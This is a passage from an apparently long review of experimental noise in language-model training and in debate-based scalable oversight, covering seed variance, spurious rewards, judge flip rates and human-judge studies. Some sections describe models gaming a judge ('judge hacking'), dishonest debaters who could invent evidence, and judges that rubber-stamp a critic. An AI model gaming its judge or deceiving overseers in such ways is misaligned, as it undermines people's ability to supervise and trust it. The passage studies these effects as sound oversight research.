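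Other evaluation settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computing clusters shifted one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation packages left one model's score at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. With three evaluations each, that 4.5-point drop could be sampling noise.

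Hardware and software can affect results because rounding differences occasionally change one word of an answer, which may change the rest. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an untrained model the same 200 problems twice, with the model set to always pick the most likely word. Between the two runs, 16 answers changed between right and wrong when 64 requests ran at once, compared with four when requests ran one at a time.

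Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, evaluating each one ten times on the small benchmarks. Several of these models were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. This starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, which is 8.3 points above the starting model, with a standard error of about 2.6 on the difference. It was also 8 points ahead on AIME 2025.

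Gains were clearer for models with no such earlier training. Three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. The developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

These retests show how well particular released models perform, but not whether training DeepScaleR again would produce the same gain, because changing the evaluation seed doesn't repeat the training run.

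### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
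| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong and random rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lower on Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the Qwen model, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Some of the gain may come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model without a user prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned the settings to each model, measured the same model at 64.3%. From that baseline, the 70.8% reached with random rewards would be a gain of 6.5 points. This comparison is rough, since the trained model might also score higher with better settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object to claims of improved reasoning, arguing that training should at least beat the untrained model's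 score with a few worked examples in the prompt.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training raised the share with code to around 90% or more, even with useless rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed fixed, a rise to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is about 8 of the 21 points gained. The model must therefore also have become more accurate within one or both kinds of answer, or gained most on the questions where it switched to code.

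The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping to explain how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. With the usual limit of 0.2, a word with probability 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. A word with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, so clipping never cuts off its increases. Clipping limits decreases for both words. Because random rewards push each word up and down equally often, this asymmetry shifts the model towards what it already tends to do.

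Two other explanations compete with this one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination of Qwen's training data with test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards go to wrong answers less often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models.

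Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add evidence that fits none of the three completely. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic, where leaked test questions can't explain a gain. One version started at 13.5%, and four of its eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. In a separate experiment, two versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the later version gained more on average, so the quality of the sampled answers can't fully explain the gains.

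Seed effects make the rest of their pattern harder to interpret. Across twelve saved versions from the later stage of OLMo's training, the average random-reward gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three versions. When half the runs succeed and half fail, an eight-run average has a standard error of around 10 points, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance. Mao and colleagues also plot the best run for each version, but they used eight runs with random rewards and only four with correct rewards, which favors random rewards in that comparison.

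These results mean that higher accuracy after training on a judge's reward doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts were informative. A control run with random rewards directly tests whether they were. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of models taught to reason in Greek, reinforcement learning cut the share of answers that lacked the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in the random-reward control.

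### Training tricks and numerical precision

Code-level choices still matter at this scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. To separate how fast a recipe learns from how far it can go, they fitted each run with the curve

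R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. If a model starts at 0.31 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B is 1, it reaches 0.46 at C_mid and 0.535 at three times that compute.

One of the largest effects came from numerical precision. GRPO uses the same ratio of new to old probabilities as PPO. If the generating program computes a probability of 0.10 and the training program computes 0.11 from the same weights, the ratio is 1.1 even though the model hasn't changed. With a clipping limit of 0.2, that rounding difference is half of the permitted increase. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

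The choice of loss function (the formula that turns advantages into weight updates) also changed the performance ceiling substantially. Three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had found for small simulated robots. Other well-known tricks, including the order of the training questions and how the algorithm averages over answers, mainly changed how fast the model learned. Researchers who rely on a short experiment can therefore choose the wrong recipe, since one that produces fast learning may have a lower ceiling.

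### Large runs on predictable curves

The same study offers the best evidence that this training can be predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their preferred recipe, and its prediction for the next 50,000 closely matched the results. A larger model's results also stayed near a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

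The first half of a run can predict the second half even if another seed would have led to a different ceiling, so predictability does not show that a result is repeatable. The predictable runs also came from selected recipes. Some of the alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues extended only stable ones. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems that resembled the training data and had automatically checked answers. The reward curve could be just as smooth with judge hacking.

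*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeated the exercise with several kinds of task. Predictions for mathematics held up well to twice the compute used for fitting, but those for coding and planning, where training was noisier, varied more.

### When only the training seed changes

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B on its own solutions. STaR trains the model on solutions that reach the known correct answer. Majority-vote self-training has no answer key, so it uses solutions that agree with the model's most common answer. Both methods used rank-32 LoRA and three rounds of 256 problems. They ran each method with three seeds and scored every run on the same 175 problems.

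| Method | Seed | Problems gained | Problems lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | +5.6 |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | +5.6 |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | +6.9 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | +4.0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | −2.8 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | −1.0 |

Majority voting had the better ratio of gains to losses with seed 0 but did more harm than good with the other two seeds. Evaluation noise can't explain the reversal, because Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to every problem, which keeps the sampling error of a change in accuracy below half a point. Ordinary error bars would have given little warning of the reversal, since resampling the test problems for a single majority-vote run gave an interval for the ratio of losses to gains only a third as wide as the range across seeds.

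Both of these methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected solutions. Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward, and it was far less stable. Three runs used the same problems in the same order, but after one round, accuracy on 60 AIME problems had gone from about 18% to 20.8% in one run, 0% in another and 29.5% in the third. All three eventually collapsed into endless repetition. If Xu and colleagues had run only the third seed and stopped after one round, they would have found an 11-point improvement. The vote's accuracy was not a reliable warning either, since in the third run it rose from 77.9% to 85.1% during the next round, as the model was breaking down. The method didn't collapse on an easier set of problems with shorter answers, so this is a failure of one configuration and not of majority-vote rewards in general.

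The Greek study also used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, on a 35-billion-parameter model. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The roughly twofold ratio of training noise to sampling noise mentioned earlier compares this 7.7-point range with a margin of ±3.4. The standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, about 2.5 times the sampling standard deviation, which is 1.7 points if that margin is a 95% interval. With only three runs, the 4.4 estimate is itself uncertain, with a range of 2.3 to 27.7.

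Much of the low run's shortfall was in logic questions and in following the requested answer format. Other behaviour barely differed across the three models, which all reasoned in Greek at a median length of 132 to 152 words. The researchers ran the seed test late in the project, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

### Published standard deviations between runs

Several other 2026 studies repeated their training with three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs, *QLPO* (2026) studied ways to shorten mathematical reasoning, and *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine-learning development. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers a related method in which a model learns from its own outputs. Where a study gives only individual scores, the standard deviation below is calculated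 from them. The figure for Mao and colleagues is calculated from the average and range of their four runs.

| Study | Training | Score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32B parameters | Coding benchmark | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7B | Coding benchmark | 0.7–1.0 |
| *QLPO* | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), 3B and 7B | Average of five benchmarks | 0.5–0.7 |
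| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning, 35B | Agent success rate | 0.6–1.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | STaR, 8B | 175 mathematics problems | 0.8 |
| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* | Self-distillation, 1.7B | Average of four benchmarks | 1.1 |
| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* | The same runs | AIME 2026 only | 3.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Majority-vote self-training, 8B | 175 mathematics problems | 3.5 |
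| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning, 35B | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Training directed by AI agents, 4B | Five subjects, separately | 0.7–6.9 |
| Mao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, correct rewards, 7B | Synthetic arithmetic | about 14 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the figure in its own experiments at about 5 points.

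The low values mostly come from runs that had reliable rewards and were scored by averaging over several benchmarks. Mao and colleagues' runs also had correct rewards, but the model started at 2.5% accuracy. Three runs ended near 90% and the fourth at 61.5%, which is what we would expect if luck matters more when a model rarely succeeds at first.

Some of the numbers include evaluation noise. The AIME 2026 score is based on eight answers to each of 30 questions. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.6 points, leaving about 2.1 from training. The choice of saved model can also affect the spread. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, one agent's mathematics results had a standard deviation of 5.6 points for the final models, but 1.7 for the models that scored best on a stand-in test during training.

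The small values may be too low. With three runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 3. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a seed test that supports their main result.

For planning an experiment, a reasonable range for the standard deviation across runs is one to five points, with three as a middle value and a separate allowance for runs that collapse. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three, the 5th and 95th percentile runs are about 10 points apart. In Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks, the same gap averaged 29% of the score range for PPO. Language model training seems steadier, but many of the improvements researchers want to detect are only a few points. None of the studies in the table trained models to argue before a judge, where the reward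 is noisier and the opponent is also learning.

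## Debate between fixed models before a model judge

Many debate experiments involve no training. The experimenters instruct two already trained models to argue and a third to judge. Uncertainty in the results then comes from the choice of models, prompts, tasks and judges instead of from training seeds. Experimenters don't make these choices at random, so ordinary error bars don't account for them, although they can change a result by more than a new training seed usually does.

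### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a large gain from debate on QuALITY, a reading test. They kept hard questions about science-fiction stories and gave each one a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. As in Michael and colleagues' study, only the debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds, could read the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the story. Debaters had 150 words per turn and a lone consultant had 300, so the transcripts were equally long. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive.

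The model judge chose the correct answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. A judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. With 400 questions, the 22-point lead over consultancy has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Even if having several questions about the same story quadrupled the variance, the lead would be more than three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

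The consultancy score is low partly by design. The consultant again argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would score 50%. A score of 54% means the judge agreed with correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones.

Most of the benefit to the judge may have come from the quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that in this experiment quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds brought no improvement. (Kenton also led the 2026 study of debate training described earlier.) Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct.

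They also compared 20 debaters, built from four models by varying the amount of selection and revision. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Persuasiveness depended most on the underlying model, so the 20 debaters are a clustered sample and support the trend less than 20 unrelated models would.

The basic result doesn't seem to depend on this optimisation. In a small project for a course on AI alignment, Fleming repeated the experiment with minimal computing power and without selecting for persuasiveness, and still found that debate helped.

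### The same comparison without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gain remains when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They turned nine question sets into two-choice tests and drew 128 questions from each. Three sets included a text hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth combined questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models judged.

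On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than alone. On the five datasets without a hidden text, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge answering alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
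| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. The design alone justifies excluding Pro 1.5, but the argument for excluding Gemma 7B depends partly on its poor result. The one significant gain is also weak evidence, because its p-value doubles to 0.074 after correcting for two judges and rises to 0.15 after correcting for all four.

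The paper contradicts itself about the image task. According to the main text, consultancy is significantly worse than the other protocols on this task, but an appendix lists the task as the exception to the low p-values comparing debate with consultancy.

If a judge is right 70% of the time, 128 questions give a 95% interval of about ±8 points, and pooling five such sets narrows it to ±3.6. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of each question, with the answers in opposite order, and averaged the results before calculating their intervals so that no question was counted twice. They also tried fewer rounds, unselected arguments, worked examples for the judge and alternating turns, and none of these made much difference. Samples of this size can rule out large effects, but not effects of two or three points.

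Debate looked better when Kenton and colleagues reanalyzed the results as if the models had chosen their own answers. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, and filtered the debates in an equivalent way. In this subset, consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The judge rejected wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but also rejected somewhat more correct ones.

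The judge was often the source of the error. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that the strongest judge had got wrong and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often already identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### From no gain to gains in three of five pairings

In a February 2026 write-up, Elasky and Nakasako also gave the judge the whole problem. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge, on Python programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Two datasets, two pairs of models, two levels of argument selection and two formats made 16 comparisons. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

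Debate failed worst on programming tasks where two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution and both were wrong. The judge could reject both, but it gave the right verdict only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge that sees two confident sides answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

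Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later tested proposer–critic debate. It beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, added three mathematics pairings.

Their score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. For each kind of answer, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A judge that accepts every answer gets a low macro-F1 (37.8 out of 100 if 60.8% of the answers are correct), just as it gets a low judge MCC.

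| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |
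| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 15.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 6.4 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 3.4 |

The last column has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, more than twice the three points assumed earlier for training seeds. Some of this spread is sampling noise, especially on the logic puzzles, since there are only 120 of them. If the rows were a random sample of pairings, a 95% prediction interval for the next pairing would run from about −8 to +26 points.

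Consultancy isn't always a fair baseline either. In all three mathematics pairings, the judge was less accurate after reading the consultant's arguments than when it saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge scored slightly higher with no arguments than with debate.

Changes in the consultancy baseline also explain why a simpler prompt nearly halved debate's lead over consultancy on code for the large Qwen pair. When Elasky and colleagues repeated both versions with a larger judge, the lead was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, which was no longer significant. Across the four combinations of prompt and judge, the debate score stayed between 83.3 and 84.7, while the consultancy score ranged from 69.2 to 82.0. For the gpt-oss judge, simplifying the prompt lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge more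 often produced verdicts that the program couldn't parse.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge can score higher on it by dividing its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. On that measure, the large Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics. Both gains remained significant, so the choice of score affects the size of the gain more than whether there is one.

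The gains between February and the later paper are harder to explain. Elasky and colleagues now blame faulty tests for the earlier programming result. Their audit flagged problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task described a ten-day range, counting both end dates, but its test required nine days. Both debaters wrote code that matched the description, and the judge's approval counted as an error. But faulty tests can't explain why debate won only one of eight comparisons on the grid puzzles. The models, tasks, score and format had all changed by the later paper, and any of these changes could have contributed to the gains.

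### A condition found in the results

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain which of the first five pairings benefited. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited, and neither held in the other two.

The condition appears to have been proposed after the results were known. The paper calls it a hypothesis and labels the statistical comparisons exploratory. It also mentions two other explanations that didn't fit the results, which were the judge's own ability and how much better the critic's model is at checking solutions than at producing them. Three successes and two failures can be ordered in ten ways, so an irrelevant measure has a one-in-ten chance of ranking every success above every failure.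 With three irrelevant measures that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one does so is 27%.

The part about the critic's ability also nearly restates the result. In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, debate must help whenever the critic started out much more accurate than the judge.

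Elasky and colleagues found that, in transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer in 67–82% of cases under consultancy but in only 16–31% once a critic took part. Judges in the successful pairings kept verifying at high rates, but the June post gives reason to doubt that this checking helped much. The large Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions on which the critic was wrong were probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were likely "just rubber stamping".

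The gpt-oss pair had shown no gain from debate on code, but on mathematics debate raised its accuracy by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 8.1. The June post therefore revised the condition to a capability threshold that depends on the domain. Such a threshold can fit almost any result unless someone measures it beforehand. The earlier paper had also rejected mathematics problems graded by their final answer as a poor test of debate. One of its examples came from OlymMATH-Hard, which is among the three sets in the new results.

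In a new test, researchers would first measure the critics and unaided judges on one set of questions and count how often each judge checks claims in trial transcripts. Before running the debates on different questions, they would publish a prediction for every new pairing and the smallest gain that counts as help. Some pairings should combine a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks, or a weak critic with a careful judge, to separate the effect of the critic's strength from that of the judge's checking. Others should mix model families, because every critic so far has come from the same family as its judge. If each prediction had a 50% chance of being right by luck, at least seven out of eight would be correct only 3.5% of the time.

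Whether a pairing counts as a success also depends on the number of questions. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points in one of the two unsuccessful code pairings and 4.6 points in the other, with nearly 1,000 questions each. The intervals for the 120 logic puzzles imply that a gain there would have to be 12 to 14 points to be detected as reliably. A pairing with a real gain of six points could therefore count as a success on code and a failure on logic.

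### Selecting the best of many samples to imitate training

Debates between fixed models can't show what happens when a model learns to win debates. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated that learning in 2026 by generating many answers and selecting the ones that did best before the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

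Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In a pool of N, the answer ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top answer out of 50 is therefore selected 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with 20. The same method can select the critiques that most weaken the proposer's case. This experiment measures whether the selected solution is correct, not whether the judge's verdict is correct.

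Selecting solutions raised accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles by about 20 points, even without a critic. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic stopped this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a critic also helped, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than debate.

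Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals, by contrast, made almost no difference overall, and the small gains on programming problems were not statistically significant. Arcadia Alignment calls this a "null result on self-play", but also says the experiment can't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The more cautious statement fits the data better, because the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, which is also when its effect should be larger. Best-of-20 selection puts so much weight on the top few answers that a pool of 50 gives only about as much information as five equally weighted answers.

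The main figure also covers only ten programming questions, and the main experiments use 28 questions across the three kinds of task. If the benefit of a better critic varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over ten questions would have a standard error of 6.3 points, so a real five-point benefit would usually go undetected. Arcadia Alignment's bootstrap intervals include this uncertainty because they resample the questions as well as the solutions and critiques.

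Sonnet 4.6 solved each of the original questions less than 60% of the time, but the broad pattern was similar on 30 questions chosen at random from those it solved only some of the time. Arcadia Alignment did not test other debater prompts. Because selection happens separately for each question, the method also can't reveal a trick that a trained model might learn on one question and use on all the others.

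### When the judge changes its mind

A model judge adds its own noise, which experimenters often try to remove by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges this way on a single cloud platform, ten times each on identical inputs. An item's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on it, and the overall flip rate is the average across items. If a judge prefers answer A in seven runs and answer B in three, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so that item's flip rate is 47%.

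Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 5% and 10% on two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5%. Gemini's verdicts varied between runs on only one item in eight, but on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences and the way cloud services group requests, but did not isolate the cause.

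The flip rate gives a standard error for judge noise. If a judge is right about a question with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With flip rate f and Q questions, judge noise adds f/(2Q) to the variance of one protocol's accuracy and f/Q to the variance of the difference between two protocols. The table applies this to 200 questions, where a three-point lead is six verdicts.

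| Flip rate | Standard error of the difference from judge noise alone | Chance that judge noise hides or reverses a true three-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.3 points | Close to 0 |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 3% |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 9% |

At a flip rate of 10%, two equally good protocols would also appear to differ by three points or more about 18% of the time. Averaging several runs of the judge reduces this noise.

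The choice of questions usually adds more error than the judge's inconsistency. Suppose the judge is right under one protocol and wrong under the other on 20% of 200 questions. The difference in accuracy then has a total standard error of about 3.2 points, and a flip rate of 5% accounts for a quarter of the variance. A perfectly consistent judge would still leave a standard error of 2.7 points, so a three-point lead would be weak evidence with or without judge noise. Ayyagari likewise found that judge noise rarely changed which models could be told apart, because the limited number of prompts already made most of the same comparisons inconclusive.

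Repeating the judgement doesn't average out systematic bias, and the flip rate doesn't reveal it. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of the arguments in 6% of debates. If the correct answer always comes first, this adds three points to the judge's accuracy, possibly in every run. Randomising the order removes the expected gain, and judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, balances the bias exactly. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in other protocols, so comparing two protocols doesn't automatically cancel it.

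Other biases are harder to balance. On one benchmark, only Gemini as judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a Qwen model, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. This may be favouritism, but some answers had been cut short, and the judges may have treated those differently. Ayyagari's judges compared open-ended answers rather than debates, so their flip rates are only a rough guide to the noise in oversight experiments.

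### Results shared by several groups

Debate's advantage is most consistent when the judge can't see the source text and the debaters can supply verified quotations. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Fleming all found an advantage in this setting, and the two larger studies used different models. But the studies are not fully independent, because Kenton and colleagues adapted their prompts from Khan and colleagues and drew their QuALITY questions from the same set of 400.

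Debate also regularly beats a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same pattern in earlier experiments with human and model judges. Beating that consultant is a modest achievement when it leaves the judge little more accurate than chance.

Several groups found that longer debates add little to a judge's accuracy. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. saw no benefit from extra rounds, and Elasky et al. found that nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In Arcadia Alignment's work, rebuttals did help on two kinds of task, but on those tasks they influenced which solution won, so this result doesn't conflict with the others.

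A critic also helped judges reject wrong answers in Kenton and colleagues' reanalysis, in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, and in Arcadia Alignment's programming experiment. The exception is the February experiment, in which two debaters defended rival solutions and the judge accepted far more wrong answers than it did after consultancy.

Whether debate beats an unaided judge that can see the whole problem depends on the pairing. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 improved a little and Gemma 7B got worse. On code, gpt-oss did no better with debate than when it saw the answer without one, while Gemini 3 Flash gained almost 19 points on logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports mixed results for weaker model judges, from significant improvements to declines. An average over these pairings would poorly predict the result for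 a new one, and none of these experiments shows whether a gain would persist if the debaters were trained to win.

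## Debate before human judges

Experiments with human judges are expensive because each verdict takes minutes of paid time. Most have fewer than 200 judges, and in several, each judge gives many verdicts.

### Arguments, quotations and a hidden story

Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words. They saw the story alone, the story with short quotations chosen by professional writers, or the story with quotations and a written argument for each answer. The 194 workers rotated through these conditions, and three of them judged each question. Quotations raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points, depending on how the wrong answer had been chosen.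 Adding arguments to the quotations lowered it by two to five points.

The released data cover 1,472 questions, with about 4,400 verdicts per condition. The 95% interval for the difference between two conditions is roughly ±2 points, or somewhat wider after accounting for workers who gave more than one verdict. Arguments in this format are therefore unlikely to have a large benefit.

The second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), came from largely the same group. It added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per verdict and used the 16 best judges from a pilot with 32 people. Under the original pay scheme, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with quotations alone. This null result is weaker than the first experiment's because the degrees of freedom in the statistical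 test imply that it included only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 13 judges would have a confidence interval of about ±6 points.

Michael and colleagues' positive result doesn't contradict these two, because they asked a different question. They compared debate with consultancy, and their judges couldn't skim the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The percentages in their error analysis are consistent with judges being wrong in 24 debates and 25 consultancies, which gives a difference in accuracy of 10.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 21.

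That interval treats every verdict as independent, but the 19 participants averaged about eight debates and five consultancies. If verdicts by the same judge correlate at 0.1, and judge skill doesn't cancel between the two conditions, the interval widens to between −2 and 23. Michael and colleagues also began collecting debates in February 2023 but only devised the consultancy condition in June, and the group of participants changed over those months.

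The experiment had no condition with quotations alone, so it can't show whether the arguments helped judges beyond the quotations. But the amount of quoted text doesn't explain debate's lead over consultancy, since judges saw only 61% as much of it in debates.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. A second debater added little because judges could usually tell when a GPT-4 consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. Such consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

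### Advisers who lie badly and advisers who are usually right

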